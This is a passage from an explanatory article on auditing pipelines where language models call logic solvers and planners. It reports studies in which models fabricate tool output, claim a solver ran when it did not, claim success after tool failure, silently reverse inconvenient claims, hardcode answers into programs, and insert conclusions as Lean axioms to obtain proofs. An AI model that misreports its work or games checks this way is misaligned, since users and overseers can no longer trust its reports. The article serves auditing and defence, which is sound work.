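Determinism also holds only for the same version and settings. Liu and colleagues report using Fast Downward 22.12 for LLM+P. Another release might search in a different order and find a different, equally good plan. If Ana had no appointment, 9:00 and 10:00 would both be valid start times, and two versions of Z3 could return different ones. When values don't match, the auditor should therefore check whether both results satisfy the constraints, because a mismatch is not evidence of a false record.

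Many solvers also make pseudo-random choices derived from a starting number called a seed. The same seed produces the same choices. A different seed can change which solution a solver finds and how long it takes, but it cannot make a sound solver return "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable formula.

Time limits make the outcome depend on the computer. A planner that needs 190 seconds on one machine may exceed LLM+P's 200-second limit on a slower one. A limit counted in search steps avoids this problem. SMT solvers can also return "unknown", for example on some formulas that multiply variables. Like a timeout, this leaves the question open. Huang and Deng kept only formulas that Z3 decided in time, so their results do not cover such cases.

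Finally, a planner's settings determine what its answer guarantees. In the LLM+P experiments, only the `seq-opt-fdss-1` setting guaranteed optimal plans. The plans that only LAMA found might be the shortest, but LAMA's output doesn't justify reporting them as the shortest.

### How the report can misstate a correct verdict

A certificate applies to the formula and the verdict, but the user reads a report that the model usually writes. Huang and Deng distinguish the verdict that a report quotes from the conclusion it states, since a model can get one right and the other wrong. For the question about the key, the solver returned "unsatisfiable" and the correct conclusion is "yes". Four reports are possible:

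| Report | Quotes the verdict correctly | Conclusion fits the quoted verdict | Conclusion fits the actual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsatisfiable, so the key is in the coat." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Unsatisfiable, so the key may not be in the coat." | Yes | No | No |
| "Satisfiable, so the key may not be in the coat." | No | Yes | No |
| "Satisfiable, so the key is in the coat." | No | No | Yes |

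The mistake in the second report is easy to make, because "unsatisfiable" sounds like a negative answer. A check that only compares the quoted verdict with the solver's output would accept this report, which quotes the verdict correctly. Checking whether a report's conclusion fits the verdict it quotes would catch the second report but miss the third, whose conclusion fits the verdict it misquotes.

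Huang and Deng prove that, for questions with two possible answers, an auditor can catch every wrong conclusion, with no false alarms, by comparing the stated conclusion with ρ(v), the conclusion that follows from the actual verdict. Any check that ignores either the conclusion or the actual verdict will miss some errors. The last report in the table passes the comparison even though it misquotes the solver, so an auditor who wants the whole report to be accurate must also check the quotation.

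The comparison also requires extracting the report's conclusion. Huang and Deng made this easy by having models end with one line for the verdict and one for the conclusion. If the report were written in ordinary prose, a person or another model would have to work out what it concludes, and could make mistakes.

### How often models misreport

Without interference, errors were rare in Huang and Deng's experiment. They gave five small open models a formula, the verified verdict and an explanation of what each verdict meant. Four models always reported the right conclusion. The fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, got it wrong in 4 of 240 cases, but the paper does not make clear whether all 240 were Llama's. If the five models shared them equally, Llama's error rate was about 8% rather than 1.7%.

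This test was easy because there were two possible conclusions and the prompt included the rule for choosing between them. In a related test, DeepSeek-R1-8B tried to solve the formula again instead of reporting the verdict it had received, and it often ran out of time. Huang and Deng also found that untrusted text in the prompt can make models misreport a correct verdict.

There is little other direct evidence, because most studies of these pipelines score only the final answer. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model converts the solver's output into an answer, and it lists mistranslated output as a source of error. But the paper counts these mistranslations together with mistakes in the meaning of the formal input, so its results do not show how common they are.

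Research on summarization suggests that a model might be more likely to misreport a solver's answer when that answer conflicts with the model's beliefs. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models summarize paired documents that differed only in whether the main claim agreed with the model's beliefs. Every aligned model summarized less faithfully when the claim conflicted with its beliefs, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some summaries reversed the claim without indicating the change.

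The test included mathematical claims, but the silent reversals were concentrated in documents on safety-related subjects, so these figures may overstate the risk that a model will silently reverse an ordinary solver verdict. The finding still matters for pipelines because a solver is most useful when it contradicts the answer the model would have given.

A model can also claim success when the tool has failed. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a request and a record of a tool that had failed, and collected 3,600 responses. With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of the responses falsely claimed success, compared with 0.8% when the models had to fill in separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action.

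The tasks did not involve solvers, and the errors depended heavily on the prompt. Among the first three models tested, false claims were close to zero with neutral prompts but reached 85.0% when the prompt required a choice between fixed answers. A pipeline may accidentally create the same situation if it allows only "yes" or "no" and the solver times out.

### Computing the conclusion by program

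Huang and Deng's remedy is to take the conclusion out of the model's hands. A complete check has to compute ρ(v) anyway, so the program that computes it can simply print it. For the key, the program needs only a short table:

| Solver's result | Text that the program prints |
|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | Yes, the key is in the coat. |
| Satisfiable | The facts do not settle whether the key is in the coat. |
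| Unknown, or out of time | The solver did not reach a result. |

The third row extends Huang and Deng's two-verdict model and prevents a timeout from being reported as a "no". The language model can still write an explanation below the printed line, but nothing guarantees that it is right. Huang and Deng make the same point about proof assistants, where the kernel certifies the theorem but not the language model's explanation of it.

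A similar rule can apply to numbers. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) recommends that the system report a number only if it can trace it to a verified tool result, and give no answer when verification fails. This stops the model from inventing a cost, but the model could still describe a cost of 22 as 22 minutes, so the program should print the unit as well. For plans, a developer can write a sentence template for each type of action and have the program fill in the names, producing sentences such as "Take b5 off b3".

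The remedy works only when the solver's verdict determines the answer. If Ana's colleague asks why no slot fits, the verdict "unsatisfiable" doesn't give the reason, so the model has to write the reply. Huang and Deng prove that in such cases no program can reliably check or replace the model's conclusion using the verdict alone.

The program also has to translate the verdict into the right answer to the particular question. Suppose the model had added "the key is in the coat" to the facts instead of its opposite. "Unsatisfiable" would then mean that the key cannot be in the coat, but the program would still print "yes". Developers can prevent this by having the model write only the facts and the conclusion, and having ordinary code add the "not". The model could still write the wrong facts or the wrong conclusion.

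## How can an auditor check that the solver was run and its verdict used?

An auditor can check that the solver was run and its verdict used by examining a record that the pipeline makes while it handles a request. The software that runs the solver has to write this record, because a model can generate text describing a solver run that never happened. With a complete record, the auditor can run the solver again on the same formal input and compare the result with the recorded verdict and the report.

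### What to store

| Stored item | For Ana's meeting | What the auditor does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's message | Judges whether the formal input is faithful |
| Prompt and model version | The instructions and worked examples that the model received | Finds out what else shaped the translation |
| Formal input | The three lines, exactly as Z3 read them | Runs the solver on them again |
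| Solver version and settings | Z3's release number, seed and time limit | Recreates the original conditions |
| Raw output | "unsat", Z3's word for unsatisfiable | Compares it with the new run |
| Certificate, if the solver writes one | A refutation proof | Checks the verdict without trusting Z3 |
| Report | "No two-hour slot fits." | Compares it with the verdict |

The formal input in the record has to be the text the solver read, which may differ from what the model wrote. Gurram (2026) tested the effect of such a difference in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, where models answered questions using simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools. In some runs, the software changed one detail of the model's first tool call before the tool received it, for example replacing London with Manchester. Across 1,085 pairs of runs on the same task, the change raised the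 share of wrong answers from 52.4% to 74.5%.

In 286 pairs, the answer was right without the change and wrong with it. In at least 152 of these, the model had written the correct details, so a log of the model's output alone would have shown no mistake. Solver pipelines also contain software that alters the model's text, such as the script in DUPLEX that turns a structured list into PDDL. A bug in such a script could change the problem even if the model's output was correct.

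### Why the model's word is not evidence

A model can write "Z3 returned unsat" whether or not Z3 ran. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites four conversations in which a model presented invented output as the result of executing code. Users sometimes confronted the model about fabrications, but in other conversations they did not comment on the claims. The study also found many replies in which the model answered algebra questions or evaluated short pieces of code without saying how. Even when such an answer is correct, the user cannot tell from it that no program ran.

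Gurram measured how often models report tool results without calling any tool. The share ranged from 0% of runs for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini-2.0-Flash at 38.5%. These are minimum figures, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model judge flagged.

The software around the models caused much of the problem. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model called no tool, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same response. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software but in 93.5% with its native tool-calling interface.

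These rates are a poor guide to current products because the models are old and the tools were not solvers. But an auditor can look for the same flaw in any pipeline by checking whether its code can accept an answer before a pending solver call has run.

Reading the answers carefully doesn't reliably reveal that a model ran no tool. Three people graded a sample of Gurram's runs, comparing each answer only with a description of its task. In eight cases, at least two of them accepted a plausible result from a model that had run no tool.

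A real tool call may not have done what the answer implies. A forum user, Jayjader, quotes a passage, apparently from OpenAI, saying that a training bug gave GPT-5.1 a habit of using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This evidence is secondhand, but the risk applies to solvers too. A call to Z3 with a trivial formula, or with one that already contains the answer, still leaves a genuine entry in the log, so the auditor has to read the formal input as well as confirm that the call took place.

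### Who should write the record

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the model can only request a tool call. Ordinary software, called the runtime, executes the call and writes a receipt before the model sees the result. The receipt contains an ID, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so changing one number in Ana's three lines would produce a different hash. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model doesn't have, so the model can't forge one.

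Basu tested the system on 1,800 prepared responses, 1,200 of which contained a deliberately inserted error. The system detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 91.3% of false claims that a tool had found nothing. The second kind of error matters for planners because "no plan exists" is a possible verdict. Real errors may be harder to detect than the inserted ones, which followed fixed patterns.

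Receipts like Basu's are not enough for an audit. A hash can confirm that a stored file is the original, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it, so the pipeline also has to keep the full formal input and raw output. The signature formula in Basu's paper covers only the ID, tool name, two hashes and time. Changing the recorded number of results would therefore not invalidate the signature, although Basu writes that it would. An auditor should recompute unsigned details like this number from the raw output.

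In Basu's design, the same key creates and checks signatures, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a system that creates signatures with a private key and checks them with a public key, so an outside auditor can hold the public key without being able to forge receipts. The system provides no way to sign text written by the model. Neither design stops a dishonest operator from signing a false receipt, because the operator controls the runtime and its keys.

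The receipts in *Epistemic Guard* also record separately whether a call ran and whether it succeeded. An auditor can therefore tell a solver timeout from a solver call that never started.

A pipeline can attach a genuine receipt to the wrong answer. If it handled two scheduling requests, it might pair the "unsatisfiable" verdict from one with the report for the other. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) addresses this by tying each claim in an answer to the execution that produced it. In a solver pipeline, one signed record could hold the hashes of the request, formal input, raw output and report, so that nobody could swap one of them without invalidating the signature.

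### Replay step by step

To replay the decision about Ana's meeting, the auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Compute the hash of the stored three lines and check that it matches the receipt.
2. Install the recorded version of Z3 and apply the recorded seed, time limit and other settings.
3. Run Z3 on the stored lines. The model should not translate the request again, because it might write different lines.
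4. Compare the new output with the recorded output. Both should be "unsat".
5. Work out the answer that this verdict implies, which is that no slot exists, and compare it with the report.

A mismatch at step 1 means the file or the receipt has changed. If Z3 returns "sat" at step 4 under the same conditions, the recorded output may be false, but the auditor should first rule out a solver bug or a missing setting. A timeout at this step is inconclusive. A mismatch at step 5 means the report misstates the verdict.

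Hu and colleagues treat the replay of stored objects and agreement with a fresh execution as separate properties. The distinction is useful because an auditor who no longer has the right version of the solver can still find a mismatch using steps 1 and 5.

Gurram replayed 10,396 stored tool calls and reproduced every result, apart from dates that depended on when the tool ran. The replay covered only tools whose output depends entirely on their input. It excluded the calendar tool because sessions running at the same time could change the calendar. A solver pipeline has the same difficulty if its formal input refers to a live calendar or price list. In that case, the pipeline should store the formal input after the software has filled in the data.

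If a replayed verdict matches the recorded one, that doesn't prove the solver ran originally, because the model might have guessed the verdict. If a model guesses correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that 50 replays all match is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the chance is about 60%, so even 50 matches would be weak evidence that the solver ran.

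Details in the solver's output are harder to guess than its verdict. For example, Fast Downward prints how many states it expanded during the search, and a model that had not run it would be very unlikely to produce the right number.

If a company doesn't give the auditor any receipts, Basu suggests independently re-executing the deterministic calculations. This tests whether the result is right but doesn't show how the product obtained it.

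### Testing whether the verdict affects the report

A solver may run and return the right verdict while the model ignores it and reaches the same conclusion by itself. A replay will not reveal this, but an auditor with a test copy of the pipeline can test for it by changing the verdict the model receives. For Ana's meeting, the software would give the model "satisfiable, 9:00" in place of "unsatisfiable". If the model still reports that no slot fits, the verdict did not determine the report.

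When Gurram changed models' tool calls, most models' error rates rose by 24.6 to 36.0 percentage points, but Gemini-2.0-Flash's rose only from 94.9% to 95.4%. It had called no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually nothing to change. An earlier version of Gurram's analysis had counted the small increase as the model rejecting bad input. If a report stays the same after such a change, the model may have noticed a wrong result or may never have used the tool, and the auditor needs the execution record to tell which.

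### The contract study

What happens when a model and a solver decide the same formulas separately? Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested this on confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a contract clause, P, with a statement, H, and has one of three labels:

- Entailment: "P and not H" is unsatisfiable, so the statement must be true if the clause is.
- Contradiction: "P and H" is unsatisfiable, so the statement cannot be true if the clause is.
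- Neutral: both combinations are satisfiable, so the clause does not settle the matter.

The examples come from ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real agreements. Its original labels reflect how people interpret contracts, often with unstated assumptions. Wang and colleagues relabeled 400 examples under the strict definitions above and changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral. In one neutral example, the clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The statement is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. This doesn't follow from the clause, because the purpose of the disclosure may not be stated in the agreement.

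They then added variants that supplied the missing assumption, bringing the total to 610 examples. Strict labeling was hard even for people. Two annotators agreed on 81% of labels, and a logician settled the rest.

Five models translated the clauses and statements into first-order logic. In one condition, the model then wrote a Python program for Z3, and Z3's verdicts determined the label. If the program failed, the model had up to three attempts to fix it. In the other condition, the same model chose the label from the formulas itself. For comparison, the models also labeled the original text without formulas. The figures are percentages.

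| Model | Correct, text only | Correct, model decides from formulas | Correct, Z3 decides | Z3 programs still invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48%. The model's own decision was more accurate than Z3's in every row, but this doesn't mean that the models reason better than Z3, because an invalid program gives no verdict and the paper's breakdown of errors suggests that such programs counted as wrong answers. Z3's labels were right for about 64% (60.3/93.9) of GPT-OSS-120B's valid programs, close to the 65.3% that the model scored by itself across all examples. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the same calculation raises Z3's accuracy from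 45.3% to about 59%.

The figures for Claude have a different problem, which is that they are inconsistent. With 74.5% accuracy and no invalid programs, 25.5% of the labels should be wrong, but the paper's breakdown of Z3's errors for Claude adds up to only 12.0%. The unexplained 13.5 points exceed the 8.5-point gap between the two routes, so it is unclear which route was more accurate for Claude.

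### What scope laundering shows

Wang and colleagues use the term "scope laundering" for cases in which Z3 returns neutral but the model reports entailment or contradiction as if it had run the formal reasoning. They found it in all five models, with shares from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen's share falls to 28.6% when they exclude invalid inputs. The lower figure is better because an invalid program produces no neutral verdict for the model to contradict.

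The paper doesn't specify what these are percentages of. They are probably not percentages of all 610 examples, because only 15.6% of Qwen's programs were invalid, and removing that many cases could not reduce 52.5% to 28.6%. Without the denominator, an auditor can't convert the shares into numbers of contracts.

It is also doubtful that the models could have run Z3. Wang and colleagues write that they prompted each model to classify "by running the solver", but they don't describe a tool for running it or print the prompt. If the models had no solver, every label on their route was their own judgment, and the disagreements show only where that judgment differed from Z3's. Presenting such a label as the solver's result would still be misleading, because the model should have replied that it could not run the solver.

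If Z3 returns neutral for a model's program but the model reports entailment, the reported label is not Z3's verdict on that program. The mismatch doesn't show how the model reached its label. The model may have judged the formulas itself, or gone back to the contract and used an assumption that the formulas lacked. If it had access to a solver, it might also have run a different program.

Disagreement between Z3 and the model also doesn't show which label is correct. If the formulas omit part of the clause, Z3 may return neutral when the right answer is entailment. Less often, Z3 correctly returned entailment or contradiction and the model missed it, usually because it overlooked a constraint implied by the formulas. This happened in 0.7% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and up to 4.4% for Claude.

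Agreement between the model's label and Z3's verdict does not prove that the solver ran, because the model can predict the verdict correctly without running Z3. Comparing labels can therefore expose some false claims of a solver run but cannot confirm a true one. A receipt from the runtime would have done both.

### Fallback answers

Logic-LM, the system by Pan and colleagues that connects a model to four solvers, answers without a solver when its formal input won't run. Such a fallback answer can be useful, but it has none of the solver's guarantees. An overall accuracy figure combines both kinds of answer:

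accuracy = r × s + (1 − r) × f

The pipeline's accuracy is *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*, where *r* is the share of inputs that run, *s* is the accuracy of the solver's answers and *f* is the accuracy of the fallback answers. Suppose 70% of inputs run, 90% of those give the right answer, and 60% of fallback answers are right. The accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.63 + 0.18 = 0.81, or 81%. Of those 81 points, 63 come from the solver and 18 from the model alone.

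An auditor can't see this split from the total accuracy. If only 40% of inputs ran, again with 90% right, and 75% of fallback answers were right, the accuracy would still be 36 + 45 = 81%, but more than half of the correct answers would have come from the model.

*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists Logic-LM's accuracy with GPT-4 on AR-LSAT, a set of logic questions from the US law school admission test, as 43.04% with fallback answers and 19.56% without them. Only 32.6% of its solver inputs ran, and 60.0% of those gave the right answer. The model alone therefore supplied 23.48 of the 43.04 points, more than half. Its fallback answers were right about 35% of the time, which is about how often GPT-4 was right when it answered every question without a solver.

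On easier problems, fallback made little difference. On ProofWriter, a set of questions about rules and facts, Logic-LM scored 79.00% without it and 79.66% with it. On LogicalDeduction, a set of ordering puzzles, the score fell from 88.00% to 87.63%. Adding fallback answers cannot lower a score that counts missing answers as wrong, so the two LogicalDeduction figures probably come from different runs.

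A solver can decide many answers but add less to accuracy, because the model might have answered many of the same questions correctly by itself. In the 81% example, the solver decided 63 points, but if the model would have scored 60% without it, the solver added only 21. Ni and colleagues report an extreme case with a newer model, Kimi-K2.5. Their own pipeline obtained a usable solver verdict for 99.13% of AR-LSAT questions and scored 95.43%, but the model scored 95.65% without the solver. With DeepSeek-R1, the pipeline raised accuracy from 83.04% to 93.83%.

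A pipeline can also give fallback answers that nobody designed it to give. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) gave models unusable tool results in 1,024 test cases. No response was dishonest when the tool returned an error status, but 45.3% were dishonest when it returned "ok" with a missing, corrupted or otherwise unusable value. In the dishonest responses, the model either stated a value that the tool result could not support or invented a reason for declining.

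The tests did not involve solvers, but developers can apply the finding to them directly. If a planner times out and the software passes the model an empty plan marked "ok", the model may invent a plan. The software should instead tell the model explicitly that the planner timed out. If the model then gives an answer, the record should mark it as a fallback. Developers may have to write their own instructions for handling tool failures, because Sethi and colleagues found that none of the nine agent frameworks they examined specified what a model should do when a tool fails.

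### What a published result should disclose

A published accuracy figure for a solver pipeline should come with:

- the share of cases in which the solver returned a verdict, and the accuracy in those cases;
- what the pipeline did in the remaining cases, and the accuracy of any fallback answers;
- how the score treats timeouts and invalid inputs;
- the same model's accuracy on the same cases without a solver;
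- any corrections that people made to the formal input.

The last item matters for the contract study, in which Wang and colleagues mention that some formal inputs were still invalid after the automatic repairs and needed manual correction. They don't state how many, so a reader can't tell how much of the reported accuracy depended on those corrections.

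## How can an auditor tell whether the model translated the problem or solved it?

An auditor can tell by checking whether the formal input already contains the answer, and by changing parts of the pipeline to see what the result depends on. A signed receipt can show that a solver ran on a particular file, but not that the solver had anything left to work out. If the model solved the problem first and wrote the answer into the file, the solver will return that answer as a genuine verdict, and a replay will reproduce it.

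### How the answer gets into the formal input

The model can state the conclusion as an axiom, which the solver accepts without proof. Suppose again that a key is in the drawer, the coat or the car, that it is not in the drawer, and that the user asks whether it is in the coat. These facts don't settle the question. With x, y and z for the three places, a model could still write this in Lean, after declaring the three letters:

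```
axiom h1 : x ∨ y ∨ z
axiom h2 : ¬x
axiom h3 : y
theorem goal : y := h3
```

The first two axioms are the user's facts. The third is the answer, and the "proof" in the last line just cites it. Lean accepts the file because inferring a statement from itself is valid.

A model can also solve the problem itself and write a program that only prints the answer. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-OSS-120B had to write a Python program to plan a meeting with a friend across town. In its reasoning, the model worked out that the user should wait at Nob Hill until 10:58, travel 17 minutes to Presidio and meet Robert from 11:15 to 1:15. Its program stored these steps as finished sentences and printed them.

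The third form is a constraint that leaves only one possible answer. Suppose Ana's appointment ran from 9:00 to 10:00, so the two-hour meeting had to start at 10:00. If the model guessed 9:00 and added the line s = 9, Z3 would return "unsatisfiable" and the user would hear that no slot exists. If it added s = 10, Z3 would return the right time, but it would only have checked that time against the other lines, not searched for it. A result of "satisfiable" would still mean that the time meets the written constraints, but "unsatisfiable" could mean only that the model guessed wrong.

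A model can also solve part of a planning problem when it writes the goal. If a user asks for any arrangement in which no two red blocks touch, the model may pick one such arrangement and write it as the goal. The planner then finds the moves to reach that arrangement, but another one might have needed fewer moves.

The test is whether each line has a source in the request, and the line s = 10 has none. A single possible answer is not suspicious by itself, since the faithful constraints for Ana's earlier appointment also allow only 10:00.

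### Programs that repeat the model's reasoning

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before their output. Amonkar and colleagues examined the traces of three open models, which wrote 2,000 programs in Python, Z3's notation or PDDL for calendar, meeting, logic-grid and block-stacking problems.

In 85% of the traces, the model tested or ruled out possible answers itself, although the Python and Z3 prompts told it to leave the solving to the program. Most of this work was redundant, because the program usually computed the answer again. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took at least part of the answer from the trace.

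| Kind of program | What it does | Number | Correct when the trace's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | Prints the trace's answer | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | Computes an answer, with some of the trace's decisions written in | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | Searches, in an order or with a tie-break that favors the trace's answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | Searches under every constraint | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

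An independent program can correct a mistake in the trace, while a hardcoded one repeats it. But when the trace is right, an auditor can't tell them apart by accuracy. All 26 hardcoded programs with a correct answer passed the test, and every kind of program was right at least 93% of the time when the trace was right.

The auditor has to read the program to see whether it computes anything, because matching answers in the trace and the output are not evidence of copying. Where Amonkar and colleagues could compare the two, independent programs printed exactly the trace's answer 88% of the time, usually because both were right.

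The 9% figure is a rough guide at best, because 40 of the 47 hardcoded programs came from GPT-OSS-120B writing Python for the meeting problems, and a language model assigned the labels. A person later agreed with 38 of 40 labels, but had seen the labeling model's evidence first. The formal language seems to matter more consistently. On the same problems, models did more of the solving themselves when they wrote Python than when they wrote Z3 or PDDL, probably because they have to design the search procedure for a Python program.

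### The formalization-gaming study

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models obtain proofs by misstating the problem. They count an error as formalization gaming if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not have allowed. This definition depends only on the error's effect, so an auditor can apply it without judging what the model intended.

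In one study, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 received 303 logic problems in English, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from a similar set called Multi-LogiEval. The models wrote the premises as Lean axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, then tried to prove the theorem or its negation. If neither proof worked, the model was to answer "uncertain". This setup gives a model a lot of freedom, because every premise enters as an axiom and Lean doesn't check whether an axiom came from the problem or the model made it up.

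In one-pass generation, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together. Kim and colleagues varied the prompt in three ways:

- In the baseline, the model chose its own answer.
- In the directed condition, it had to prove the conclusion true in one run and false in another, or report failure.
- In the nudged condition, the prompt also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, and it no longer included an example of reporting failure.

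In two-stage generation, the model first wrote the axioms and theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. It then received this file and the original English text, with instructions to supply the proof and change nothing else. Every condition ran three times, and the model had up to three attempts per stage to fix errors Lean reported.

The table compares the baseline with two-stage generation. "Compiled" is the percentage of files that Lean accepted. For two-stage runs, this is the second stage's percentage. The last column covers only cases in which the model answered true or false.

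| Problems | Model | Method | Compiled | Answers correct, of compiled | True or false answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | GPT-5 | One pass | 98.2 | 85.3 | 93.8 |
| FOLIO | GPT-5 | Two stages | 81.6 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| FOLIO | DeepSeek-R1 | One pass | 94.6 | 86.6 | 93.9 |
| FOLIO | DeepSeek-R1 | Two stages | 85.7 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| Multi-LogiEval | GPT-5 | One pass | 99.3 | 72.2 | 98.2 |
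| Multi-LogiEval | GPT-5 | Two stages | 89.7 | 59.1 | 90.9 |
| Multi-LogiEval | DeepSeek-R1 | One pass | 97.3 | 70.5 | 96.7 |
| Multi-LogiEval | DeepSeek-R1 | Two stages | 95.3 | 65.7 | 82.8 |

### No systematic gaming in one pass

Across the one-pass conditions, 87% to 99% of files compiled, and Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming. Models that had to prove a wrong answer mostly reported failure.

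The paired runs provide the most direct evidence. If the premises are consistent, a faithful translation can support a proof of the conclusion or of its negation, but not both. In each directed or nudged condition, a model proved both sides of 7 to 11 FOLIO problems in at least one run. Most of these problems were faulty. In one group, the premises state both that James works in the lab and that he doesn't, so any conclusion follows from them. After Kim and colleagues removed eight faulty problems, GPT-5 had four such cases in the nudged condition, and the other FOLIO conditions had none. Multi-LogiEval still had 3 to 11 per condition, because some questions were ambiguous and some translations were unfaithful.

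Kim and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 judge whether the formal input behind each of 124 wrong answers was faithful to the problem. It judged 95 (77%) faithful. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a valid proof from faithful axioms should give the right answer. Many of the 95 must therefore involve a wrong label, an ambiguous or contradictory problem, a reported answer that doesn't match the proof, or an error Claude missed.

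Kim and colleagues checked 50 cases by hand and found six errors that the judge had missed. In one problem, the judge missed that DeepSeek-R1 had translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. The model's trace had reached "uncertain", but it answered "true", and the correct answer was "false".

The judge found unfaithful input behind 17 of 49 wrong answers in the nudged condition, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two conditions. The numbers are small, but the hint in the nudged condition may have contributed to the difference. This suggests that an auditor should check the prompt for any pressure to produce a proof.

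### Added axioms in two stages

When the two models had to work from a locked file, they failed in different ways. GPT-5 added axioms during the proof stage in 107 of its 909 runs. Kim and colleagues excluded two of these because the problems were faulty, and the judge classified the other 105:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge that the premises don't state | 17 |
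| An invented fact | 13 |
| A fact that contradicts the other axioms | 12 |
| Another kind of error | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mainly after a proof failed. On the 73 problems where it added axioms in some runs but not in others, the runs with added axioms took an average of 2.06 attempts in the second stage, compared with 1.31 for the runs without them.

The experiment's design contributed to the result. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model could not return to the first stage to repair a bad translation. The prompt also asked for the complete file, not just the proof, which let the model insert an axiom. A developer can prevent this by having ordinary software paste the model's proof into the stored file. Some of the 107 cases would then have shown up as failed proofs.

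DeepSeek-R1 changed the locked axioms only twice. It made its errors in the first stage, where it mistranslated premises, and neither the comparison between stages nor the judge reliably found them. Kim and colleagues don't report how many of these errors there were, but DeepSeek-R1 gave 111 wrong true-or-false answers in its two-stage runs. Making few changes between stages therefore did not mean that its formal input was right.

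### Case 177

In FOLIO problem 177, one premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion states that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. To derive the conclusion, a prover needs a rule that if a country won the most medals in the place where an event was held, it won the most medals at that event.

| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Premise in the first stage | `WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo` | `wonMostMedals US lastOlympic` |
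| Theorem to prove | `WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics` | `wonMostMedals US lastOlympic` |
| Change in the second stage | Adds the theorem as an axiom | None |
| Reported answer | Uncertain | True |

GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully but couldn't prove the theorem without the rule. It then added the conclusion, but did not rely on the resulting proof and answered "uncertain". If it had added the rule instead, an auditor could have judged it, though even the rule needs care because Tokyo also hosted the games in 1964.

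DeepSeek-R1 wrote the premise as if it already referred to the last Olympics, so the premise and the theorem were identical. Its trace includes the comment that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The proof needed one step, and the model correctly answered "true".

Comparing the stages flags GPT-5, whose user would have received a cautious answer, but passes DeepSeek-R1, which made the problem's only real inference when it was supposed to be translating. Scoring the answers also favors DeepSeek-R1. An auditor who read the English premise next to the axiom would have seen that DeepSeek-R1 did more than translate, because only the premise mentions Tokyo.

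### Locking the file and proving both sides

Comparing the file before and after the proof stage reveals any axiom the model added during that stage. This needs no judge, because a program can compare the two versions line by line. However, the comparison can't reveal an answer that was already in the first version.

Lean's `#print axioms` command, which lists the axioms a proof depends on, also helps with the first version. For the key, the list would include h3 but neither of the user's two facts, a clear sign that the proof doesn't use the problem. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), a prompt that asks a model to formalize the rules of a game requires this list to be free of `sorry`. The prompt also warns that a clean proof about the wrong system is worthless, especially if the formal rules are stricter than the game's. The model might then prove that a move is impossible when the game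 allows it, just as the added line s = 9 made Ana's meeting impossible.

If the auditor has the solver try to prove both the claim and its negation from one stored file, two successful proofs mean that the axioms contradict each other. The file about the key would pass this test, since h3 proves that the key is in the coat and nothing in the file proves that it isn't. To find out whether the model adjusts its translation to the answer it has to reach, the auditor must have it translate the problem separately for each side, as Kim and colleagues did. Even then, a model that makes the same mistake both times will pass.

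### Changing one fact

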